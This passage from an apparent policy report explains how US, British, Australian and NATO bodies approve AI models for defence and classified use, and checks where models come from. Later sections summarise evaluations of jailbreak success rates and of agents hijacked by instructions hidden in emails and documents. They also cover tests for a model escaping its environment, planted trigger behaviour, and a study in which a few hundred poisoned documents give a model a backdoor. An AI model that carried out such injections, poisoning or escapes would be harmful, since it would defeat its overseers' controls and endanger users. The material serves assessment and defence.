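These definitions are more useful than a general demand for trustworthy AI because each suggests a different test. A model might follow instructions well on a system that keeps no logs, so nobody could find out afterwards why it left out a name. That would be a failure of control, which the unit could fix without changing the model's weights. Poor steerability is harder to fix and may require going back to the supplier.

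But the definitions contain no numbers, and someone else has to specify what "as required" and "given conditions" mean. If version 3 omits an important report on one morning in fifty, it might be reliable enough for an analyst who also reads every report but far too unreliable for an officer who reads only the summary. The unit has to write down its own requirement before it can say whether Model A meets the memorandum's standard.

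Two documents should have made this easier: a governance policy for AI in national security systems, due about 3 September 2026, and standard test methods, due about 3 October. The White House wanted the policy to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary federal systems. It isn't clear that either document was ready on time. The test methods may never become public, since the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence must submit them "at appropriate classification levels", and two White House officials review them before publication "where appropriate". An authorising official should therefore ask the NSA for the current methods and not rely on a web search.

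The department issued AI guidance to its acquisition leaders in October, but on another subject. Harper (2026) reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance was meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

The memorandum also called for a joint strategy setting baseline AI security practices, due on the same October date, and for a test range for national security uses of AI if Congress funds it. It rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, and the accompanying guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as revoking certain restrictions from the Biden administration. Until the replacements are issued, some agencies may have fewer written rules for AI than they had in May 2026.

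### The rapid deployment framework in the 2027 bill

A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the next year's defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains a different section 1512 from the one already in force. The proposed section would have the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer create an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The committee's summary describes the framework's purpose as rapid onboarding, security, authorisation, deployment and governance of AI systems on the department's enterprise AI platforms, a description that fits GenAI.mil.

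This could close the gap between approving a host and putting a model on it, since one process would handle both. But the officer who leads the team that must write the assessment standard under the 2026 act would also become responsible for getting models to users quickly, and those two jobs can conflict. A single office can at least ensure that the fast process uses the standard tests. If a test takes three months and the deployment target is shorter, though, the officer will have to decide whether to relax the test or the target.

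The next section of the draft would require the department to update its policies on AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, including requirements for testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation. The rules could cover even a morning summary for analysts if commanders began using it to choose targets.

The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) in *Time*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because of the war in Iran, and the House had arranged to attach a disputed voting bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the leaders of both armed services committees, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). At that point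 either chamber could still change or drop the proposed rapid deployment framework.

### Claude and Gemini

The department began using AI models while these rules were still being drafted. Anthropic's Claude was the first on its classified networks, under the 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Press accounts of the deal do not make clear which official accepted the risk, for which version of Claude, or after what tests. Claude ran inside Palantir's product on Amazon's hosting service, so the decision probably relied heavily on the existing approvals for those two.

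Google's Gemini came next, on unclassified networks, when the department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only model. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credits a unit of the department's research and engineering office with the launch but doesn't name an authorising official or a version of Gemini. It describes all tools on the platform as certified for CUI and Impact Level 5 (IL5), "making them secure for operational use".

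The department's only claim about the quality of Gemini's answers was that checking them against Google Search ensured reliable outputs and dramatically reduced the risk of hallucinations, which are confident statements that a model has made up. It gave no error rate, with or without the search. Search probably helps with public facts, such as the name of a foreign minister. It can't help much with information that Google has never indexed, such as an internal maintenance schedule, and much CUI is of that kind.

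Staff took up the platform quickly. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, and the War Department reported that they had also deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Many of these may be little more than saved instructions, but each is a new deployment that users created after the platform received its IL5 grade. No assessor could have examined them all. An official who approves a platform like this is in practice also approving whatever its users can build on it, so the limits on those agents deserve as much attention as the model.

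### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

In May the War Department announced its agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said all eight "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7. This describes future deployment, and the announcement contains no model version, test result or signed authorisation. Some of the companies make models and others are better known for chips or cloud services, so the "capabilities" could be models, computing power or software.

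An agreement of this kind allows a company to supply the department and sets the terms, but it doesn't approve any of the eight companies' models for IL6. Engineers still have to build the service on the secret network, and the service then needs DISA's provisional authorisation and the unit's own ATO.

A supplier can settle some conditions of classified work in its contract, and OpenAI has published some of its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will stay involved. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other checks that run around the model, and won't supply a version without guardrails. It had earlier held back from classified work because, it says, "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready".

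That last statement, which comes from the supplier, is the closest thing to a readiness judgement in the public record of these agreements. The terms may also conflict with NSPM-11's bar on material changes that the government hasn't approved. Suppose OpenAI tightened a filter and the model stopped summarising reports about explosives. The weights would be unchanged, but the morning summary would omit those reports. A contract for Model A should specify whether a change to the filters counts as a material modification and who is told about it first.

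### ChatGPT and Grok

On 31 August 2026 the Department of War added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models to GenAI.mil, accrediting both for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. Both arrived later than their suppliers or the department had first suggested. The department announced a Grok agreement in December 2025 in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* and aimed to deploy the models early in 2026, but they came into use about eight months after the agreement. OpenAI announced its plans in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026, more than six months before launch.

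Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the best public account of those months. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate the requests people will make. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

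In the second half of its task, the NSA treats the model as a possible source of trouble as well as something to protect. A host assessment under DISA's published guide includes no such test. The former official didn't describe the tests, the version of ChatGPT or the results. Trying to keep a model inside its environment also doesn't show the unit whether the model's summaries are accurate.

The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular job), "with additional features sequenced over time". It suggested planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that the data staff enter stays in the military environment and that OpenAI doesn't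 train its models on it. These terms address confidentiality, but later features could bring other risks, since a ChatGPT that can send messages poses different risks from one that can read an uploaded memo.

Officials have also described a limit on use. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that neither the department nor OpenAI intends to use GenAI.mil's models for fighting, and distinguishes the platform from the classified AI that the department is developing and testing for combat. The distinction is sensible, but a statement of intent gives less protection than a condition in an ATO, and logistics work can also end up supporting combat.

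The Department of War's release on Grok calls the product Starshield AI's Grok for Government, although the December agreement was with xAI, so a careful official would check which company is now responsible for it. Users can save "playbooks" that store an office's knowledge for reuse, and can choose between Auto, Fast and Expert modes. The modes complicate testing because a model that answers quickly may make mistakes it would avoid with more time to reason, so a good result in Expert mode doesn't show that Fast mode will perform as well.

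GSA reportedly reviewed Grok's safety and reached an unfavourable conclusion. The defence release mentions no review by GSA or anyone else, so it neither confirms nor refutes this. If GSA did review Grok, the defence officials who accredited it ought to have read the findings. The framework due in 2027 must include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which would be of little use if officials received only the favourable ones.

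### Whether any model has its own grade

| Announcement | Level | The department's word for it | Testing it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, December 2025 | IL5 | "Certified" | None, apart from a general claim about the benefit of web search |
| Eight companies, May 2026 | IL6 and IL7 | "Agreements" | None |
| ChatGPT Mil, August 2026 | IL5 | "Accredited" | None; Nextgov's source described DISA and NSA checks without results |
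| Grok, August 2026 | IL5 | "Accredited" | None |

None of these announcements grades a model separately from its host. At most, they give an Impact Level for a named product. The department also hasn't explained whether "certified" and "accredited" refer to a provisional authorisation, an ATO or both.

Other sources also use the word "cleared". The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls the military's Gemini "cleared for Impact Level 5 use". In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, DefenseScoop's report on the August launch, Vincent (2026) explains that the levels are for hosting environments and services, then says that each of the frontier models has cleared IL5. The releases support only the narrower claim that staff may type CUI into these products.

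The department may grade models in private. The NSA's work on GenAI.mil suggests that somebody examines more than the cloud, and a classified evaluation of a specific version of a model may well exist. But other officials can't use a grade in their decisions if they can't find or cite it.

### Speed, several vendors and unpublished tests

The department has a reasonable case for moving fast. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch of GenAI.mil that there is "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 describes surging demand, and usage of GenAI.mil supports this, with 1.7 million users by the end of August. Many of them use models at home and will notice if the one at work is a year behind. For routine paperwork, a long wait for a better-tested model could do more harm than the errors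 it would prevent.

The department also has good reasons to use several vendors. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for work on text, and that people should be able to choose. A second supplier gives the department a fallback if it loses the first, as happened when a dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Air Force Personnel Center says users can also get a second and third opinion. However, language models learn from much of the same public text, so three of them may repeat the same mistake, and a user who sees them agree will be more confident in it.

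More vendors also mean more testing. If the unit has 200 old reports with summaries by experienced analysts, it can test three models on them with little more effort than testing one. Without such a set, it will probably choose a model by reputation.

Critics of the policy have different concerns. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. A commentator in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* worried more about the tools, which "in some cases can be quite unreliable or fail", and about users who trust them too much.

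Leaving the tests unpublished makes that second problem worse. Telling staff to be sceptical is of limited use if they don't know which errors to look for. An analyst who knew that a model got dates wrong in 4% of summaries and names in almost none would check the dates. An analyst who knows only that the product is accredited at IL5 will either check everything, which removes most of the benefit of using it, or check very little. Outsiders also can't tell a thorough evaluation from a quick one when both are announced in the same way.

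Details of the NSA's attacks would help the next attacker, so the department has a fair reason to withhold the methods and any weaknesses that remain open. That is a weak reason to withhold the model's version number, the date of the test, the tasks it covered and the rate of ordinary errors. The department already publishes a catalogue of authorised cloud services with their Impact Levels, and it could list the model versions each service offers without telling an adversary how to break them.

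The unit doesn't have to wait for that, because its authorising official can ask DISA and the NSA directly for whatever they hold on version 3, including the test conditions and any failures. If the agencies tested version 2 instead, or tested only whether version 3 could escape its environment, the official will at least know which tests the unit still has to run.

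## How other governments and NATO approve models

Since November 2024, Britain's defence ministry has had a published framework that requires stricter approval for riskier uses of AI. The Pentagon must finish a roughly equivalent framework by June 2027. One British intelligence agency has also published software for approving individual versions of a model. Australia's public rules for generative AI depend mainly on how sensitive the data is and who supplies the service. NATO has agreed on principles and planned a certification standard, but relies partly on its members' own procedures.

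| Approach | What officials grade | Who signs | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence | Each use of AI, by risk | Anyone from a service's own managers to a minister, depending on the risk | Tests across the intended conditions of use, repeated after updates |
| GCHQ's model registry | Each version of a model | A technical reviewer and a senior responsible officer | A model card describing the model |
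| Australia, for routine government data | The host or supplier, then the agency's system | Home Affairs for the suppliers it names, and each agency for its own system | A check on foreign influence over the supplier, but no set test of the answers |
| NATO | An AI application within a defined use | NATO or national authorities, under existing procedures | Tests of safety, security and robustness throughout the application's life |

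### Britain's risk ratings

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers AI that the ministry builds or buys for a defence need. Its examples range from personnel tools that use language models to software that recognises objects in surveillance images. It does not cover search engines, or common office tools when their output could do little harm.

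Staff give each use one of five ratings that combine the likelihood and impact of harm. The organisation concerned, such as the Army, decides on Minor and Moderate uses and can delegate the decision. Major uses go to a department-wide body such as the investment committee. Critical uses, and apparently Severe ones too, go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry calls this an ethical risk rating, but its ethical principles include reliability and security, so a model that is only inaccurate could get a high risk rating.

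The rating measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A project could therefore lower the level of approval it needs by promising safeguards. If a team writes that an analyst will check every summary, a Major use may become a Moderate one, and the decision moves from the centre of the ministry to the team's own service, even if nobody has shown that the analyst catches the errors. Whoever signs should ask for evidence about the safeguard as well as the model.

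The ministry's evidence rules centre on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. Testers must cover those conditions, their limits and realistic unusual cases, and show that the AI behaves safely outside the domain. Developers must keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate, and a separate team does the verification. After an update, testers check old abilities as well as new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

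These rules fit a model trained to recognise tanks better than they fit Model A. Its maker trained it on a huge amount of text, most of which the ministry will never inspect, so a British unit would have to rely more on its own tests. The ministry accepts that its teams may need extra testing capacity when a supplier can't provide enough evidence.

### How far Britain has put the rules into practice

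The Ministry of Defence described the directive in 2024 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Each part of the ministry now has a responsible AI senior officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year, explains that they make sure others have a process for developing, testing and certifying systems, but don't do this work themselves. Government interviewees in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) called the capacity to check AI in defence "nascent" and "not mature", though they also saw pockets of excellence.

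The tools have since improved. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners, describes short model cards that record a model's purpose, performance and limits. Separate system cards cover risks from the model's surroundings. This division is useful for Model A, because a change to its document library would alter the system card but not the model card.

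The Ministry of Defence has also begun testing suppliers' models directly. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform where suppliers run their models on defence tasks, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that the platform went live in March 2026. In one competition, the ministry's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, suppliers had to show how well their models detect military objects. Such results are better evidence than a written bid, but object-detection results wouldn't help anyone judge a model that writes summaries.

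The ministry has not published the minimum evidence required for each of the five ratings. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, urges it to do so. If Model A is rated Moderate, a team knows who must approve it but not whether 50 test summaries are enough or 500. In April 2026, the ministry also opened a three-month route for buying software and AI, which leaves little time to settle the question separately for each purchase.

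### Who approves the system's security in Britain

Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL includes most routine business, with a SENSITIVE marking for material that needs more care. The security rules for these levels still apply under JSP 936, so a system for SECRET data needs a security decision as well as a risk rating.

Britain's Ministry of Defence now holds project owners and delivery teams responsible for the security of what they build. Defence Digital's *Secure by Design* (2023) announced the end of the ministry's old approach, in which accreditation often came at the end of a project. The ministry's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) requires the senior responsible owner, the person in charge of a project, to ensure that the team either follows the new method or completes accreditation. This gives teams good reason to think about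 security early, but the person who wants a model in service quickly may also decide whether its remaining security risk is tolerable. American intelligence agencies forbid the same official from being both assessor and approver.

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the civil department that runs Britain's benefits system, requires staff to get a governance board's approval before they use certain data with an AI tool. The rule covers personal data and anything classified OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher. DWP therefore grades AI tools by the data involved, whereas another British department grades them by how they are used.

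### GCHQ's registry of model versions

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built a model registry called Bailo and released its code publicly. Bailo comes closer to a model clearance than any other public example here, because reviewers approve a named version. In GCHQ's published documentation, each new version is a separate "release", which a technical reviewer and a senior responsible officer must both review and approve. Karner and colleagues describe one review as technical and the other as a policy review.

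Because two reviewers must sign, an engineer who is satisfied with the error rate can't also decide whether the agency ought to use the model for that purpose. The model's owner chooses both reviewers, however, so their independence depends on whom the owner picks. The documentation describes what the software can do, but GCHQ may require more, or something different, before it lets a model read TOP SECRET intercepts.

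Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed building on Bailo for AI that security agencies buy from outside suppliers. The supplier and the agency would fill in a system card together, and the agency would use it in an assurance case, a file of evidence on whether the system is fit to deploy. One person they quote warned that assurance can easily become a "rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer doesn't scrutinise it properly. The risk is greatest with a model like Model A, because its maker wants the sale and knows far more about the model than the agency does.

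### Australia's rules by classification

Australian agencies follow the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's common security rules. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* on generative AI covers information marked OFFICIAL, which includes ordinary government business. The department's list, *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025), dates the advisory to 7 October 2025.

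An agency may offer its staff a generative AI product if it runs on a host that the government has certified, or if it comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Any other provider must first be assessed for foreign ownership, control or influence. The certified hosts include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Australian firms such as Vault Cloud. Each agency must then put the product through its normal authorisation process for technology.

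That process often uses assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, under its Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). They examine a system's security controls and report on them. An authorising officer in the agency that will use the system decides whether to accept the remaining risk, much as an American authorising official does.

Australia exempts Anthropic from a further ownership check for routine data, while the US defence secretary has designated the company a supply chain risk. Both decisions apply to the company rather than to its models.

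The rules get tighter as the data becomes more sensitive. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* forbids staff to put anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above into public tools. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that in the Finance department's guidance from March and April 2026, the tool staff may use also depends on the data's classification, whatever the task.

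The 2025 advisory doesn't cover PROTECTED, the next level up. Home Affairs told iTnews that it was discussing rules for that level with suppliers (*Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*). Approval for OFFICIAL data won't carry over, so an agency that wants to use Model A on PROTECTED data should ask the department for its current position.

### NATO's principles and planned certificate

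NATO's members have committed to six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps put them into practice. NATO describes the board as a forum for the allies and the focal point for governing responsible use, so it probably coordinates policy rather than approving particular models.

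NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. According to NATO (2023), the standard would include quality controls and help companies and institutions check that their AI projects comply with international law and the alliance's values. The board planned to finish it by the end of that year, but Britain's defence ministry still described it as under development in November 2024. If a supplier calls its model "NATO certified", an official should ask for the certificate and check which standard, version and use it names.

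In its AI strategy, NATO expects AI applications to be tested within defined uses throughout their life, under its own certification procedures, national ones or both. One ally's approval may therefore be the main evidence available, but other allies don't have to accept it. Under JSP 936, the responsible AI senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. An American ATO for Model A would give that officer evidence to consider, but wouldn't by itself establish that the model meets British policy.

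### Drafting logistics plans from Secret data

Suppose a headquarters wants version 3 of Model A to draft plans for moving fuel and ammunition. The model would read Secret data on units' locations and remaining supplies, and a planner would check each draft before issuing orders.

JSP 936 lists logistics planning among the uses it covers. The ministry hasn't published a rating for this case, but a draft plan that a planner has time to check might be rated Moderate. If the model sent orders directly to drivers, the rating should rise, even with the same data and model weights. Testers would need cases such as a closed bridge, a missing stock report or fuel figures in the wrong unit.

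The ministry also lets teams argue that AI poses no more risk than the people it replaces, and gives route planning as an example. The headquarters could give Model A and experienced planners the same past operations and count how many units would have run short under each. The average could still mislead, because the model might make the same mistake for every unit on the same morning, while planners tend to make different mistakes from one another.

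The Australian approach depends mostly on how the data is classified. A headquarters handling Secret data can't use public tools and needs a system authorised for that level. But a rule based on data alone applies equally whether the model plans deliveries of boots or of missiles. An authorising officer could consider the difference, although the generative AI advisory doesn't require it.

Now suppose the headquarters is planning a flood evacuation from public maps and tide tables. The Australian rules could let staff use an ordinary chatbot, subject to their agency's own policy, because none of the data is sensitive. British defence staff would have to rate the use first, and the rating would take into account the possible loss of life, since a wrong tide time could strand people.

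Grading by use has the opposite weakness, because it can miss how sensitive the data is. If a model made a mistake while correcting the spelling in a list of ammunition stocks, the mistake would probably do little harm, but the list itself would be valuable to an enemy. Britain deals with this by applying its security rules alongside JSP 936. It also gives any model developed with classified data at least the same classification as the data, and tells teams to consider a higher one.

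Data grading is popular because it is easy to apply. A clerk can read the marking on a document in a second, whereas two sensible teams may rate the same use differently, and each has some reason to choose the rating that needs fewer signatures. But the marking was meant to measure only the harm from disclosure. For the fuel and ammunition plans, most of the danger on an ordinary day comes from flaws in the plan, which can do harm even if the plan stays secret.

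### Requiring a domestically controlled model

Some governments want companies or agencies subject to their laws to own and host the models they use, and to be able to change them. According to CSIS, Britain has set up a £500 million unit to back domestic AI companies, and a government directive in March 2026 told departments to prioritise British suppliers. France's armed forces have an agreement with Mistral, a French model developer. France also has SecNumCloud, a state security qualification for cloud hosts, not models.

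The main benefit of a domestic model is independence from other governments' decisions. If the headquarters depends on an American model, a change in US export rules could stop it from receiving a repair or moving the model to a new site. JSP 936 tells teams to assess foreign export controls on models, data and algorithms, so that the ministry can keep operating and modifying what it has bought. A domestic developer may also find it easier to provide cleared engineers and fine-tune a model on secret data without sending anything abroad.

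A country that insists on a domestic model has fewer models to choose from. If no domestic company makes a leading model, the country has to accept a weaker one or wait while somebody pays to build a better one. A small national supplier may also go out of business, and with few rivals it can charge more and improve its model more slowly. Allies that each insist on their own model will have more systems to connect, and more of one another's test results to interpret, when they plan together.

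A rule based only on a supplier's nationality would not be enough, because a domestic supplier can still refuse certain uses or change its filters. Its product may also depend on foreign technology. For example, a British company could build its product on an American model and run it in a foreign cloud. CSIS recommends that suppliers disclose the models underneath their products, the other components, and the countries where the computing takes place.

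A government can get some of the benefits of domestic control by contract. CSIS suggests placing the weights and training data with a neutral third party, which would release them if the supplier failed or refused access. It also suggests requiring minimum notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service, and tools for moving to another provider. Such terms could keep an existing model running after its supplier left, provided the headquarters using it had the necessary chips and staff, but they wouldn't produce the next version. That may be enough for planners who can go back to spreadsheets for a month. Forces that can't move fuel without the model have a much stronger case for accepting the drawbacks of domestic control.

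## Checking where the model comes from and who controls it

Once the unit knows that a Secret network can hold its reports, its authorising official has to find out who owns Model A's developer, where the weights came from, what data trained them, who can change the model or switch it off, and which uses the contract forbids. Public records usually show who owns a company, but hardly anyone outside the developer knows what data it used. A disagreement over permitted uses has kept Anthropic and the Department of Defense in court since March 2026.

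### Who owns the developer

An official can look up a developer's ownership in share registers, company filings and the US government's screening lists. Companies that do classified work also go through a formal review of foreign ownership, control or influence. This is strong evidence of who holds the shares but weaker evidence of who influences the company, because a government can steer a company it doesn't own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes leading Chinese developers that run heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power.

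Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bans some AI from the defence department's systems based on who owns the company that made it. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the defence secretary had 30 days, until mid-January 2026, to have AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek removed. The ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any company in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a defence contract. A separate provision, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

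The act is looser about other Chinese developers. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that is based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), is under such a nation's unmitigated control or influence, or appears on either of two government lists of restricted companies. But the act only required the secretary to consider issuing guidance against those companies' AI, and contractors have to avoid it only if the secretary issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and the law firm Freshfields' summary, *AI Supply Chain and Security*, both describe a broader ban that applies to covered nations generally. An official who relied on either might reject a model that the act does not ban, so it is worth asking the department what guidance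 is in force.

The secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, testing and evaluation for national security, operational military activities such as counterterrorism, and "mission critical functions", which could cover almost any important task.

Freshfields expects that companies will have to certify that they comply, and warns that a false certificate could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. A signed certificate is therefore better evidence than an assurance in a sales meeting. But the person who signs it may not know what is inside a model the company got from someone else.

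### Where the weights came from

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An American contractor could therefore offer a model built on DeepSeek's weights, even though its ownership papers raise no concerns. Section 1532 covers any "successor" AI that DeepSeek develops. Because it doesn't define "successor" or specify whether a contractor's retrained copy counts, a cautious official would assume that such a copy is covered.

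A digital fingerprint can identify an unaltered copy of a published model, but a mismatch doesn't rule out that the model was built from a published one, because even light fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. Specialists with access to the weights can compare them with those of known models, since light retraining changes most weights only slightly. Makers of closed models rarely allow this. When they refuse, the unit has to rely on a signed statement naming any model the supplier started from, preferably backed by training records.

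Even an accurate country label shows only who did a model's final training, which is just part of where the model comes from. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of training their models on huge numbers of answers from American models such as Claude and GPT, a technique called distillation. A Chinese model may therefore have learned some of its abilities, and perhaps some of its habits, from an American one.

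### How Chinese models did in CAISI's tests

CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, has published evaluations of several Chinese models. They include NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI.

| Model | What CAISI tested | Main results |
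|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek and four US models on 19 benchmarks | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, November 2025 | Ability, and political questions in four languages | It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
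| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Ability and cost, with no security tests | It was about eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards | No public hijacking attack succeeded, but it never refused to help build working cyberattacks in ten test tasks |

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers instead of using the developer's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It also downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran that model on its own servers. The results are therefore close to what an agency would see if it ran these models itself.

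CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 could be hijacked by running it as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It hid instructions in that material, a form of prompt injection, and checked whether the agent carried them out. CAISI chose the attacks that worked best against each model from 31 publicly known ones. It also used software to generate new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

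Some of that last gap may come from filters rather than the weights. CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' extra safeguards switched on. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, because an agency that downloads the model gets none. The gap might narrow if the unit added its own filters to an open model.

The Kimi result shows that a test can easily miss a problem. A unit that tested the model only in English would find little slant, and might then use it to summarise reports written in Chinese. Suppliers' own figures can also mislead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared about as capable as models released two months earlier, but CAISI, whose tests included some that aren't public, found it similar to one released eight months earlier. Any supplier can choose tests that flatter its model, so the unit should give more weight to tests that the maker of Model A has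 never seen.

CAISI has a political mandate as well as a technical one. A presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI reported both good and bad results for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so independent confirmation would help. The safeguards are meant to stop users from doing harm, so they matter a great deal when criminals can download the model, but less to a unit whose cleared analysts only want a summary.

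### Whether origin is a good guide to risk

If the unit runs an open-weight model on a network with no internet connection, a foreign developer can't collect the reports, alter the unit's copy of the model or switch it off. In that respect, the unit would have more control over a downloaded Chinese model than over an American one it used through the supplier's cloud. But anything the developer trained into the weights is still there. The Chinese model can still produce a slanted summary about Taiwan, and it could contain a hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain phrase in a report.

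A model's country of origin is a poor guide to anything the unit can measure for itself. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 both come from China, but R1-0528 was easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. CAISI tested them at different dates, with different attacks and comparison models, so the results can't be used to rank the two. But the results are far enough apart to show that a national average is weak evidence about a particular version.

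The case for judging a model by its origin is stronger for hidden behaviour, because tests can't rule it out and a hostile government has both a motive to plant it and the means to pressure a developer. The House Homeland Security Committee argues along these lines, having found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's benchmarks aren't designed to find a planted trigger, so a model that has one could still score well.

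For Secret reports, it makes sense to exclude developers that a rival government can pressure, since comparable models are available elsewhere and the unit loses little. The argument for excluding them is much weaker for an office that wants to sort public newspaper articles offline, if the law allows it to use their models. Model A needs testing for either use, even if it comes from an American or British developer, because outsiders can tamper with a friendly supplier's training data too.

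### What data trained the model

Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a page describing the Kimi model for software developers, lists both the collection and the labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". Makers of closed models usually describe their training data only in general terms. The best evidence would be a dated inventory of sources, a record of who could add to them, and logs from the supplier's filters. Such records can show that a supplier was careful, but not that every document was harmless, and a few hundred harmful documents may be enough to compromise a model.

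*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how few poisoned documents are needed to give a model a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular phrase. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary training text. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

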